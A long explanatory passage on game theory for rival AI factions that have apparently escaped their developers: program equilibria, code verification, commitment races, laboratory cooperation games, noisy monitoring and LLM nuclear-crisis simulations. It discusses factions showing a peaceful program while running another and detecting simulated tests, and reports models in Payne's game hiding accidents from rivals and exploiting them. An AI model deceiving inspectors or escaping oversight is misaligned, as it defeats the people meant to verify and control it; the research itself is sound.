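When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Eventually one of these nested runs cooperates by chance. Each run above it then copies that choice, up to the original program, which cooperates too. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

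Each run has a probability *e* of ending the chain, so the average number of runs is *1/e*. If *e* is 0.05, two copies need 20 runs on average, counting the first. At 10 milliseconds each, that takes a fifth of a second. A limit of one second allows 100 runs, and the chain has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of still going after that. If both factions run their own chains independently, the probability that at least one exceeds the limit is about 1.2%.

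| *e* (chance of sparing a certain attacker) | Average runs | Unfinished after 1 second | Unfinished after 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 5 | almost 0% | 11% |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | almost 0% | 0.6% |

The last column covers a faction that spends 0.9 seconds of a one-second attack on detection and response. To finish checking as reliably as before, it would have to raise *e*, the probability that it holds fire without checking, to 0.40. This would still deter attack in Oesterheld's game, because a player who always defects would average $2.20 instead of the $3 from cooperating. But a faction that expects an attack to destroy it could hardly accept a 40% chance of doing nothing.

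Ten milliseconds per simulation may also be optimistic. Simulating a rival's decision takes about as long as the rival takes to make it, unless the simulator has better hardware or a shortcut. If the rival needs a tenth of a second to decide, a one-second limit allows only ten simulations, which again leaves 60% of the chains unfinished. A faction therefore gains little from thinking faster if its rival is equally fast and uses that speed to do more reasoning per decision.

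Oesterheld explains to Filan that rivals' programs don't have to make the nested calls if they are recognisably of the same type. Such a program can work out in advance that the chain will end in cooperation, or draw the chain's length at random and calculate the result directly. The two factions don't have to choose the same method, since Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) showed that simulating programs and proof-based ones cooperate with each other.

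A third faction makes checking take much longer. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an online essay, notes that if each run has to simulate two opponents, it starts 1.9 further runs on average instead of 0.95, so the runs multiply instead of dying out. The tenth level of simulation alone would contain about 600 runs. A program could avoid this by simulating just one opponent chosen at random, but it would learn nothing directly about the other.

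*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) instead uses a shared random signal to make all the programs stop at the same level. The programs are certain to finish eventually, but they need two favourable draws in a row, which takes about 420 levels on average at *e* = 0.05. Even at 10 milliseconds per level, the average would be over four seconds.

Economists typically model delay by discounting payoffs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* applies this to computation, reducing a player's payoff the longer its program runs, and finds that a wide range of cooperative outcomes remains possible. A decision window penalizes lateness more sharply than a gradual discount, because an answer that arrives just after the window closes may be worth nothing.

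### When the check does not finish

A faction that runs out of time before finishing its check must still choose what to do. The same online essay describes a program that simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if it has no answer by then. Anyone who inspected this program would conclude that it was willing to cooperate, but it would still defect on a peaceful opponent that took too long to simulate. According to the essay, this can happen with any method of checking if resources are limited.

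Critch and colleagues show that holding fire by default is not always safer. They compare a trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its rival will defect, with a suspicious one, which defects unless it can prove that its rival will cooperate. If the programs search long enough, two trusting programs defect on each other and two suspicious programs cooperate. Löb's theorem explains both results. In each pair, both programs find the proof they are searching for, and acting on it makes the prediction true. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty to predict what the suspicious pair would do, and around 95% guessed wrong.

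The results reverse when the searches are too short to find a proof, because each program then falls back on its default:

| Rule that both factions follow | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire unless there is proof of attack | Both hold fire | Both attack |
| Attack unless there is proof of restraint | Both attack | Both hold fire |

More time to think makes the suspicious pair safer and the trusting pair more dangerous. The trusting rule also fails when time is short. If it can search only proofs of ten characters, it can't prove that even an always-defecting program will defect, so it cooperates and loses.

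Critch and colleagues also examine a rule that resembles pre-emption, under which a program defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead the rival to defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other if they can search long enough for a proof. These theorems apply to programs that decide by formal proof, which real AI systems don't do. But the theorems suggest that a faction should spend its time looking for proof of restraint rather than proof of hostility.

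A faction could combine that search with a less drastic default. It would hold fire if it found proof of its rival's restraint, and otherwise return to its sensors and action threshold instead of attacking automatically. Two copies with enough time would still cooperate by the same argument from Löb's theorem, because that argument depends only on what they do after finding the proof.

A faction can then treat an unfinished check as evidence and combine it with the prior probability of attack. Suppose that a peaceful rival's simulation fails to finish 0.6% of the time, and that a hostile rival always writes slow code to stall the check. If the prior is 1 in 10,000, an unfinished check raises the probability of attack to only 1.6%. If the prior is 1 in 100, as it might be in a crisis, the probability rises to 63%. A faction with an action threshold of 60% would then strike, while one with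 good backups and a threshold of 92% would wait. If only one hostile rival in ten stalls, and the rest fail to finish as often as peaceful ones, the 63% falls to 15%.

### Applying the models to real AI systems

All these programs rely on each faction running the code it shows. Di Giovanni and Clifton name this as a practical obstacle, since a hostile faction could show a peaceful program and run another. The best technical answer is probably a secure chip that computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that the software can't read. The rival compares this fingerprint with that of the code it has already inspected. If the factions are on opposite sides of the planet, the check takes at least 0.2 seconds, so it could fit into a one-second window. However, the rival has to trust the chip's maker, and a faction could keep a second data centre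 without such chips.

A rival's code may be unreadable even when it is genuine. Modern AI systems get most of their behaviour from learned weights, which are billions of numbers rather than instructions a person wrote. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer write in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving things about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible. This is one reason they prefer simulation, which requires running the weights but not understanding them.

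A simulation is only informative if the rival behaves the same way in it as in reality. In the online essay on open-source games, a program tests its opponent by running it against a player that always cooperates. The opponent recognises this player, cooperates with it, and then defects in the real game. Di Giovanni and Clifton guard against this by never telling a program how deep in the chain of simulations it is. An AI faction would be harder to deceive about whether it was in a simulation, because it might expect sensor data and network traffic that a simulator couldn't reproduce in time.

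Another approach is to inspect only a small part of the system. A faction could put a short, ordinary program between its learned weights and its weapons that can block an attack. A rival could then prove properties of this program without understanding the weights. This would help considerably, but the faction would also have to show that its weights had no other route to the weapons, and a system skilled at breaking into computers might find one.

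The files are often too large to inspect during an attack. Sending a one-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes 80 seconds. The full inspection therefore has to happen well before a crisis, leaving only the fingerprint check for the decision window.

The rival may change between the inspection and the decision to act. If it updates its software once a day on average, at random times, an hour-old inspection has a 4% chance of being out of date and a day-old one has a 63% chance. A software fingerprint shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. Factions could agree to announce updates and allow a new inspection before using them, but this would slow their own improvement. An agreement that covered only the short program controlling the weapons would slow them less, since that program would rarely need to change.

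A rival with many copies is easier to inspect than their number suggests, because identical software has identical fingerprints. One thorough inspection can cover every copy that matches, and a fast reasoner can check the fingerprints in parallel. With random sampling, if 10 copies out of 10,000 were secretly hostile, inspecting 100 would give only about a 10% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would require inspecting about 2,600. Neither method finds copies that the rival hasn't disclosed.

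These methods need shared standards. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Di Giovanni and Clifton also doubt that independently trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. Factions that had escaped from their developers would have to agree on standards themselves, which they might manage given some weeks of peace.

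### Disclosure that helps an enemy

A faction may also refuse inspection because of what the rival would learn. Oesterheld remarks to Filan that trading firms don't publish their algorithms because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. AI factions have more to gain from disclosure, since it could help them avoid a war, but the code that shows their peaceful intentions might also reveal how to defeat them.

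Di Giovanni and Clifton model this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers a split, and war follows if the second refuses. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is weak or strong. Suppose, for illustration, the territory is worth 100 units and war would do 10 units of damage to each side. A weak army would win 30% of the time, so the second country would expect 20 units from a war. A strong army would win 60% of the time, so it would expect 50.

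If the first country thinks the second country's army is probably weak, its best offer is about 20 units. If the army is actually strong, the second country refuses and they fight. But the first country expects only 30 units from war against a strong army, so both would have preferred any split that gave the second country between 50 and 70.

The strong country could avoid the war by letting its rival's inspectors assess its army. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places contains a weak point. The rival could then attack it by surprise, gaining perhaps 10 units if it picks the right place and losing 12 if it picks the wrong one. The attack isn't worth making at even odds, but it becomes worthwhile once an inspection reveals the right place. The strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out and fight a war that both sides could have avoided.

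Di Giovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which each side submits a program that reveals its secrets only if the other side's program will reveal its own and keep to the agreed action. They prove that rational players can then always reach an outcome that no alternative would improve for everyone. Their working version allows a little cheating, because it sometimes discloses or cooperates unconditionally to make sure the program finishes running. By their formula, at *e* = 0.05 a cheat could gain at most about 11% of the largest payoff in the game.

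Reading a program to check its conditions may also expose its secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton propose that both sides put copies of themselves in a secure box. Inside, the copies can read each other completely, but they can send out only the disclosures and actions that the two programs have agreed on. If a copy tries to send anything else, the box deletes its contents.

Unlike a government, an AI faction could send a copy of itself to an inspection and erase the copy's memory afterwards. But the factions would have to agree on who builds the box that holds the copies, and moving the copies into it could take longer than the attack. Di Giovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard and say no current institution or AI system meets it.

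Inspection also conflicts with relying on hidden backups for safety, because they protect a faction only while its rival doesn't know where they are. If the faction keeps them secret, the rival can't rule out that some are preparing to strike. Conditional disclosure might let the faction prove that it has backups without revealing their location, but proving that it has no undeclared ones would be much harder.

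### Commitment races

Fast reasoners may also have a reason to stop thinking early. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AI systems could face the same incentive whenever they bargain. An agent that chooses actions entirely by their expected consequences gives in to a credible threat if it expects resisting to be worse, so the agent that commits first can dictate terms. Each agent therefore wants to commit early, before it has learned much about the other or about the likely results.

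In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as an unreasonable demand, so when they meet years later they are locked into all-out war. With 100 units to divide, this would happen if one had vowed to fight over any share below 55 and the other over any share below 50. Their minimum shares would exceed the total by only 5 units, but they would fight even if each lost far more than that in the war.

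Kokotajlo notes that an agent commits "first" if it does so before learning of its rival's commitment, regardless of which came earlier in clock time. Speeding up both sides equally therefore doesn't remove the problem, though it could bring two factions to the point of commitment within seconds of discovering each other. Better verification could even make the problem worse, because being able to read a rival's code makes its threats believable as well as its promises.

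One objection is that a highly capable system would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the system faces pressure to commit before it has thought this through, so it may be less wise when it commits than it will be later. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare in human society. He replies that an AI system can bind itself just by changing its code, that some systems may be hard to retaliate against, and that people do fight when no authority restrains them. A third possible objection is that a system foolish enough to accept "commit now before the others do" would accept many similar arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

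*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that an agent should avoid simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment, so that the rival's threats can't influence it. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster. That would still be useful, since the war in Kokotajlo's example starts with a small clash.

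Program equilibrium also offers a partial solution to commitment races. A faction can commit to hold fire as long as its rival does, and it gains nothing by committing first because the promise works equally well in either order. But the factions would still race to commit when dividing what they are bargaining over, since each would rather be the player who gets $3.40 than the one who gets $1.80. They could reduce the danger by committing early to conditional restraint and leaving the terms of the division open until they had examined each other. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

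## Reaction speed and restraint in models and laboratory games

A faction that can't inspect its rival's code, or doesn't trust what it finds there, can still discourage an attack by responding quickly. How well this works depends on the reaction lag, the shortest time one side needs to respond to the other's actions. An attacker gains a month's advantage if it can harm its rival for a month before any response, but almost nothing if the response comes within a second. By this argument, factions that react faster should show more restraint.

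Economists have studied the argument for decades, mainly to find out how competing firms keep their prices high. They have tested it in mathematical models and in laboratory games that students play for small sums. It holds up well when each side sees exactly what the other does, but faster reactions can destroy cooperation when each side gets only noisy signals of the other's actions.

### The gain from cheating before a reply

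In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player chose once. In the continuous version, players collect points throughout the game and can switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, used four sets of payoffs, given here in points per second. In the hardest set, each player gets 10 while both cooperate and 8 while both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 18, and the other gets nothing.

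Suppose each player answers cheating by defecting for the rest of the game. A player who cheats then gains 8 points a second until the reply comes and loses 2 points a second afterwards. With a half-second lag, the cheater gains 4 points, and 2 seconds of mutual defection cancel that gain, so cheating is worthwhile only if fewer than 2 seconds remain after the lag. With a 7.5-second lag, the cheater gains 60 points, so cheating is worthwhile if fewer than 30 seconds remain after the lag. In a one-minute game, cheating is therefore worthwhile during the last 2.5 seconds with the shorter lag and the last 37.5 seconds with the longer one.

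How long a player is tempted depends on its rival's reaction lag. If one faction answers in half a second and the other in 7.5 seconds, the fast faction is tempted for 37.5 seconds and the slow one for 2.5 seconds. Speeding up a faction's replies therefore makes its rival more restrained without making the faction itself more restrained.

A known ending also undermines cooperation. If both players expect cheating in the last 2.5 seconds, each would do better to cheat slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier cheating time, so strictly rational players would cheat from the start, however short the lag.

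### Theories of continuous play

The economist Roy Radner showed in 1986 that this unravelling depends on players trying to gain every possible point. Friedman and Oprea adapted his argument to continuous play. With the hardest payoffs and a half-second lag, a player who cooperates until the rival defects, right up to the end of the game, scores at most 8 points less than the best possible reply would. Half of that loss comes from not defecting first, and half from earning nothing during the half-second after the rival defects. The loss is small compared with the 600 points that a minute of cooperation is worth.

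Impatience can lose a player many more points. A player who defects 30 seconds before the rival would have ends up 59 points below the best reply. With a 7.5-second lag, however, patience can lose a player up to 120 points, while defecting 30 seconds too early loses only 45. Patience is therefore the safer mistake when replies are faster. Radner called a situation a near-equilibrium if nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, and long cooperation is stable by that definition when replies are fast. An AI faction that maximised more strictly than a person might not forgo even 8 points, so Radner's argument would be less reassuring for such a faction.

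Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe (1989) removed the lag. They divided a game into finer and finer steps, limited how often each player could switch, and asked which outcomes survived as the steps shrank toward zero. After they discarded strategies that were never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, only full cooperation from start to finish remained. The unravelling can't begin because there is no last moment at which to cheat. If a player cheats at any point before the end, the rival still has time to respond.

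James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod (1993) reached a less definite result. In their model, a player has to hold each action for a very short time, which then shrinks towards zero. They found that almost any pattern of play could be stable as long as each player averaged at least the payoff from mutual defection. Both full cooperation and constant fighting meet that condition, since neither side gains by being the only one to stop fighting. Instant replies therefore make restraint possible, but theorists disagree about whether they guarantee it.

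### Laboratory games with accurate information

Friedman and Oprea tested these predictions with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The students played 60-second games in pairs, with a new anonymous partner each time, and watched each other's choices on a screen. Some could change their choice at any time. Others had eight moves per game, one every 7.5 seconds, and a third group chose only once per game. A full minute of mutual cooperation earned each player about 50 cents.

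Behaviour settled after about 12 games. From then on, pairs spent on average none of the time cooperating in the one-move games, about 30% with eight moves, and close to 80% in continuous play. The medians, which are less sensitive to a few hostile pairs, varied with the payoffs:

| Payoff for cheating / for mutual defection | Continuous play | Eight moves | One move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
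| 18 / 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

With eight moves, players mostly cooperated under some payoffs and never did under others. In continuous play the payoffs hardly mattered, because a player who cheated collected the higher payoff only briefly before the other player responded, after a median of 0.62 seconds.

Pairs also recovered from hostility. The computer chose their starting positions at random, so most games began with at least one player defecting. Of those pairs, 95% reached mutual cooperation at some point, typically within three seconds. When someone cheated before the last ten seconds, the cheater returned to cooperation first in 82% of cases, and the victim made the first peaceful move in another 16%. Fast replies kept the risk of offering peace low, since a player who got no response could withdraw the offer almost at once.

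A few players repeatedly defected for a fraction of a second and returned to cooperation before their partner could react. Each attempt earned less than a penny, and the partner eventually retaliated. An AI faction much faster than its rival could do the same with brief intrusions, and the rival might take longer to notice.

In later sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of moves from 2 to 60 per game, using the second set of payoffs in the table. Their theory predicts the median share of time spent cooperating:

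*cooperation = 1 − √2 × x × lag / (10 − y)*

Here *x* is the payoff for cheating, *y* is the payoff for mutual defection, and the lag is a fraction of the whole game. With *x* = 18 and *y* = 4, the formula gives 93% for 60 moves, 72% for 15, 47% for 8 and 0% for 4 or fewer. The results were close to these predictions. Cooperation never became established with two or four moves, and with sixty it was close to the rate in continuous play. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that the formula describes only one family of near-equilibria, but it predicted data they had not used to build it.

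The effect of the lag depends on its length as a fraction of the rivalry's length, so a one-second lag in a minute-long game is equivalent to a one-day lag in a two-month rivalry. With a lag of a tenth of a second, two AI factions that expect to deal with each other for years would have almost no reason to cheat. If they expected the rivalry to last only one second, the same lag would make cheating worthwhile for the last half second at the hardest payoffs.

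Even the fastest student has some reaction lag, so none of these games quite matched the continuous-time theories. Evan Calford and Ryan Oprea (2017) dealt with this in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, using a timing game in which both players gain from delay but each is tempted to move slightly before the other. They paused the game after each move so that the other player could respond with no lag. Behaviour then differed greatly from ordinary step-by-step play, as the theory predicted. When they allowed natural reaction lags again, behaviour stayed closer to the zero-lag result the smaller the lag was, although strict equilibrium theory predicted a complete return to early moves. This suggests that fast factions could cooperate even if their replies weren't perfectly instant.

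Most real rivalries have no scheduled end. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011) compared games of fixed length with games that could stop at random at any moment, with average lengths of 60 and 20 seconds. Standard theory predicts more cooperation with a random ending, because players have no known final seconds in which to cheat safely. But cooperation was about equal under both endings in the long games, and higher with a fixed ending in the short ones. One reason may be that a random game averaging 20 seconds has a 14% chance of stopping within three seconds, before a player who offers to cooperate early has benefited from it.

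In the fixed-length continuous games, Bigoni and colleagues found that players learned with experience to defect closer to the end. This was unexpected, because experienced players in earlier experiments with separate rounds had defected sooner. The unravelling that theorists worried about therefore weakened with practice, at least among people.

Something similar may have happened in the airline industry. In the early 1990s, American airlines adopted a computer system that let them change prices quickly and watch their rivals' prices. The US Department of Justice concluded that the system helped them keep fares high, at a cost to consumers of up to $2 billion. The airlines' restraint towards each other harmed their passengers, and a stable peace between AI factions could likewise harm people outside it.

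### Fast reactions to noisy signals

The airlines could see each other's fares, but an AI faction will often have to infer a hostile act from signals that are sometimes wrong. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that such noisy signals can reverse the effect of speed. They compared making players more patient, letting them change their actions more often, and giving them information sooner. All three have the same effect if everyone sees everything. With noisy signals, patience still helps cooperation, but among players who are already patient, changing actions more often or getting information sooner always makes cooperation harder.

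The reason is that a short period contains little evidence. Suppose a rival's cheating shifts some signal, such as the rate of errors on a network. The total shift grows in proportion to time, but the standard deviation, a measure of typical random variation, grows only with the square root of time because random ups and downs partly cancel. The gap between cheating and honest behaviour, measured in standard deviations, therefore also grows with the square root of time. If the gap is 3 standard deviations after 9 seconds, it is 1 after one second and only 0.1 after a hundredth of a second. With the alarm level halfway between the two cases, the chance that an honest rival sets off a false alarm is 7% after 9 seconds and 48% after a hundredth of a second, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

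A fast faction doesn't have to catch every hundredth of a second of cheating, because each one gains the cheat so little. It only has to make cheating a losing bet on average. Take the hardest payoffs again, and suppose that an alarm leads to a war of 500 seconds, which costs each side 1,000 points compared with peace. Cheating for 9 seconds gains 72 points, so it must raise the chance of war by at least 7.2 percentage points. Cheating for a hundredth of a second gains 0.08 points and must raise it by only 0.008. The table uses the strictest alarm level that still deters cheating in each case:

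| Time between judgements | Separation (standard deviations) | Gain from cheating until the next judgement | Average time until a mistaken war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 3 | 72 points | 25 days |
| 1 second | 1 | 8 points | 48 minutes |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.32 | 0.8 points | 4 minutes |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.1 | 0.08 points | 57 seconds |

In a one-off warning decision, a faction with too many false alarms could demand stronger evidence, but here that would make cheating profitable. Factions that judged each other every hundredth of a second would spend about 90% of their time fighting wars that nobody had provoked. The threat would also stop working, because a peace that collapses within a minute isn't worth 1,000 points to either side.

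Very slow judgement fails too. If the sides judged each other only every 125 seconds, a side that cheated could gain 1,000 points before the other responded, as much as would be lost in the war. Even perfect evidence would barely deter cheating. In this example, the best interval is between a second and two minutes.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, found the same pattern for two firms that secretly choose how much to produce and see only a fluctuating market price. Cooperation is most profitable when the firms can change output at some intermediate interval. As the interval shrinks towards zero, cooperation becomes impossible and profits fall to the ordinary competitive level, even if the firms can pay each other compensation.

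This remains true when the random shocks to the price persist over time, and even when anyone could tell at a glance from the price whether the firms were cooperating overall. Each firm still needs a reason not to cheat in the next instant, and the price in that instant gives almost no evidence of whether it did.

But the result depends on how evidence arrives, and some evidence comes as separate events. Suppose an intrusion alarm goes off at random about once every 1,000 seconds when the rival is peaceful and once every 10 seconds when it attacks. An alarm is then 100 times as likely under attack as in peace, no matter how short the interval. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain, Pearce and colleagues found that such events can support some cooperation even between very fast players.

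Reassuring events are much less useful. Suppose friendly messages arrive at random, about once a second in peacetime and once every ten seconds during an attack. In a given hundredth of a second, a friend has a 99% chance of being silent and an enemy has a 99.9% chance. That difference is too small for a sensible faction to punish silence. Factions could send messages on a fixed schedule so that a missed one would be a bad sign, but a rival planning a surprise attack could keep sending them.

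Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, raise a further doubt about how general the collapse is. In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of short-lived opponents. Fast monitoring again leaves no cooperation if cheating changes only the average of a continuous signal, but a patient player can achieve nearly full cooperation if cheating also makes the signal more variable. They call the first case a knife-edge, since even a small effect on the variability can change the result. An AI faction preparing an attack might well change both the average and the variability of its network traffic, although it could also try to keep the variability normal.

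Fast players can therefore sometimes maintain restraint under noisy monitoring, but only if their evidence stays informative as the interval shrinks. A rival has a strong incentive to deny them that evidence.

### Judging evidence in batches

Another remedy is to collect evidence for longer before acting. Two factions that could react within a hundredth of a second might agree to judge each other only once every 9 seconds. In the example above, this would reduce mistaken wars from one a minute to one every 25 days. Some economists have proposed that stock exchanges pause in a similar way and process orders in batches.

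An informal agreement to wait doesn't work, though. Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate this with two firms that agree to judge the price every second period but can see it and change output in every period. Each firm knows that if the first period's price is high, it can probably overproduce in the second without pushing the price past the alarm level, and that if the first price is low, its rival will share the cost of raising it again. Both firms therefore overproduce from the start. A few quiet seconds would similarly give each AI faction room to attack a little before the batch closed.

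Batching works only if the factions cannot see the evidence early or cannot act on it early. The short, inspectable program between a faction's learned weights and its weapons could prevent early action by allowing the weapons to be used only at the end of each batch. The rival would need to verify that program, as it would any other promise of restraint.

One real cartel did something similar. Producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, first tried to hold up its price by watching the market, but prices fell and the firms couldn't agree about who was cheating. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and a company that sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that the firms now got a month's evidence at a time and could also tell, for the first time, which of them had cheated.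 It is therefore unclear how much the batching contributed. AI factions might find it harder to identify cheaters, because it is often unclear who carried out an intrusion.

Laboratory support for the theory is weak so far. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) had 96 people in Tilburg play firms that saw only a noisy price. Players could change their output every period, every two periods or every three, and in theory cooperation could last only with the two-period interval. Overall, they cooperated about 25% of the time with the one- and two-period intervals and 21% with the three-period interval, and these differences could be due to chance.

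The predicted pattern began to appear with practice. Over seven matches, cooperation fell among the players with the shortest and longest intervals but not among those in the middle. By the end, the middle group cooperated most, although its lead over the fastest group was too small to rule out chance. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that people quickly understand why responding fast deters cheating, but need experience to learn that responding fast to noise causes mistakes. A fast AI faction could gain that experience in simulation, if the simulated rival behaved like the real one.

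Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, tested batching more directly, with 248 students at the University of Minnesota. Each period lasted 0.15 seconds and produced a public signal. If both players cooperated, the signal was bad a quarter of the time, and otherwise half the time, so one bad signal is weak evidence of cheating. Over a 15-second batch of 100 periods, cooperation produces about 25 bad signals and sustained cheating about 50, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

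The students cooperated about 10 percentage points less when signals came in 15-second batches than when they saw each signal as it came, and their payoffs fell as well. Most of the difference arose because players who faced the delay were less willing to cooperate from the first move. In theory, the students should have done far better with batches. By the standard analysis, a pair that saw each signal as it came couldn't average more than 20 points per period, while batching could raise this above 29 out of a possible 30.

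Slowing the game to one second per period made no significant difference either. Letting players announce their plans raised cooperation by about 11 points, even though the announcements weren't binding. Evdokimov and Rahman conclude that regular feedback may matter more to people than the theory allows.

These experiments don't show that AI factions could safely react to every signal, because people are too slow to do so. At the reaction time that Friedman and Oprea measured, about four signals would have arrived before a student could respond to the first, so even the group without batches was judging several at a time. A machine that responded to each signal separately would lack this accidental protection. Both experiments used only people, so it is unknown whether a machine would also share the students' reluctance to cooperate without frequent news.

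### Limited attacks and decisive ones

In all these models and games, the victim of a hostile act survives and can respond. The same is true when one faction probes a rival's network, takes some of its computing power or temporarily jams its communications. A first strike that removes the victim's ability to respond ends the game, which makes the incentives very different.

With the hardest payoffs, suppose that a successful strike lets the attacker collect 18 points a second, unpunished, for the rest of the minute, which is 8 points a second more than it would get under peace. Cheating in the repeated game was worthwhile only near the end, but here a strike is worthwhile at any time, and one at the very beginning gains the most, 480 points. A quick reaction doesn't change this if it comes after the strike is complete.

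Reaction speed helps only if the victim responds before the strike has destroyed its ability to retaliate. For example, suppose that a strike destroys the victim's retaliatory forces at a steady rate over one second. A victim that responds after 0.2 seconds still has 80% of its forces, and one that responds after 0.8 seconds has 20%. Cutting the lag from 1.5 seconds to 1.1 achieves nothing, while cutting it from 1.1 to 0.9 creates a threat of retaliation. The smooth relationship between lag and cooperation in the laboratory doesn't carry over to this case.

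Faster computing can also help the attacker more than the victim. Suppose both sides' computing becomes ten times as fast, so that the strike takes 0.1 seconds. If the victim's 0.8-second lag were all computing, it would fall to 0.08 seconds, and the victim would still have 20% of its forces when it responded. But if 0.3 seconds of the lag came from waiting for backup hardware to start, the lag would fall only to 0.35 seconds, and the strike would be over before the victim could respond.

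If a faction has backups that can fight on, it can survive a strike that would otherwise be decisive, and the results on repeated play apply again. But many small attacks can together be decisive. If a rival makes ten attacks a second and each destroys 1% of what remains, the victim loses about 60% of its capacity in 9 seconds. The victim could stop this early by answering each attack, but not if it had agreed to judge the evidence in 9-second batches. A faction can therefore safely wait for a full batch only if it could survive everything its rival might do in the meantime.

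## Crisis simulations with language models

Laboratory games show how people respond to a rival, but an AI faction would consist of machines. Researchers can study machines more directly by having language models, which are AI systems trained on text, play national leaders in a fictional crisis. Each model reads a description of the situation and chooses what its country does next.

In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with reinforcement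 learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models tended to be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario easily shifted the models' choices.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

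One country had better technology and more nuclear warheads, while the other had a much larger army and a leader who liked taking risks. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two didn't have to match, so a model could announce restraint while attacking. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess the other's move.

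The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a score that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A limited nuclear strike scored 450, and a threat against major cities scored 850. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side with the higher score, in proportion to the gap between the two. A side won the game by gaining a 5-point lead in territory.

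Both sides made nuclear threats in 95% of the games. At least one side reached a score of 450 or above, which Payne counts as tactical (battlefield) nuclear use, also in 95% of the games. The second figure may be slightly too high, because a threat against cities scores higher than an actual battlefield strike. Threats and strikes seldom deterred the rival, which de-escalated after only 25% of them.

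Eight of the 30 actions were conciliatory, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started, which happened 45 times, in about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to give in, or that they expected any concession to ruin their reputation.

The rules offer a simpler explanation. A side that made a concession lost territory unless its rival conceded at least as much, and the scoring did not reward compromise. Threats against cities also had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. The models may therefore have been playing this game sensibly, and their choices are weaker evidence of how they would act in a crisis where both sides would lose heavily from a war.

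### Accidents that only one side knows about

Payne included accidents to imitate the confusion of a real crisis. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of going wrong, depending on the model's own estimate of the risk of miscalculation. When one did, the computer replaced it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that made the move was told it was an accident.

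Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their rivals about the accidents, but none did. Some tried to exploit the accidents instead. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its rival now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use that impression to hold on to territory.

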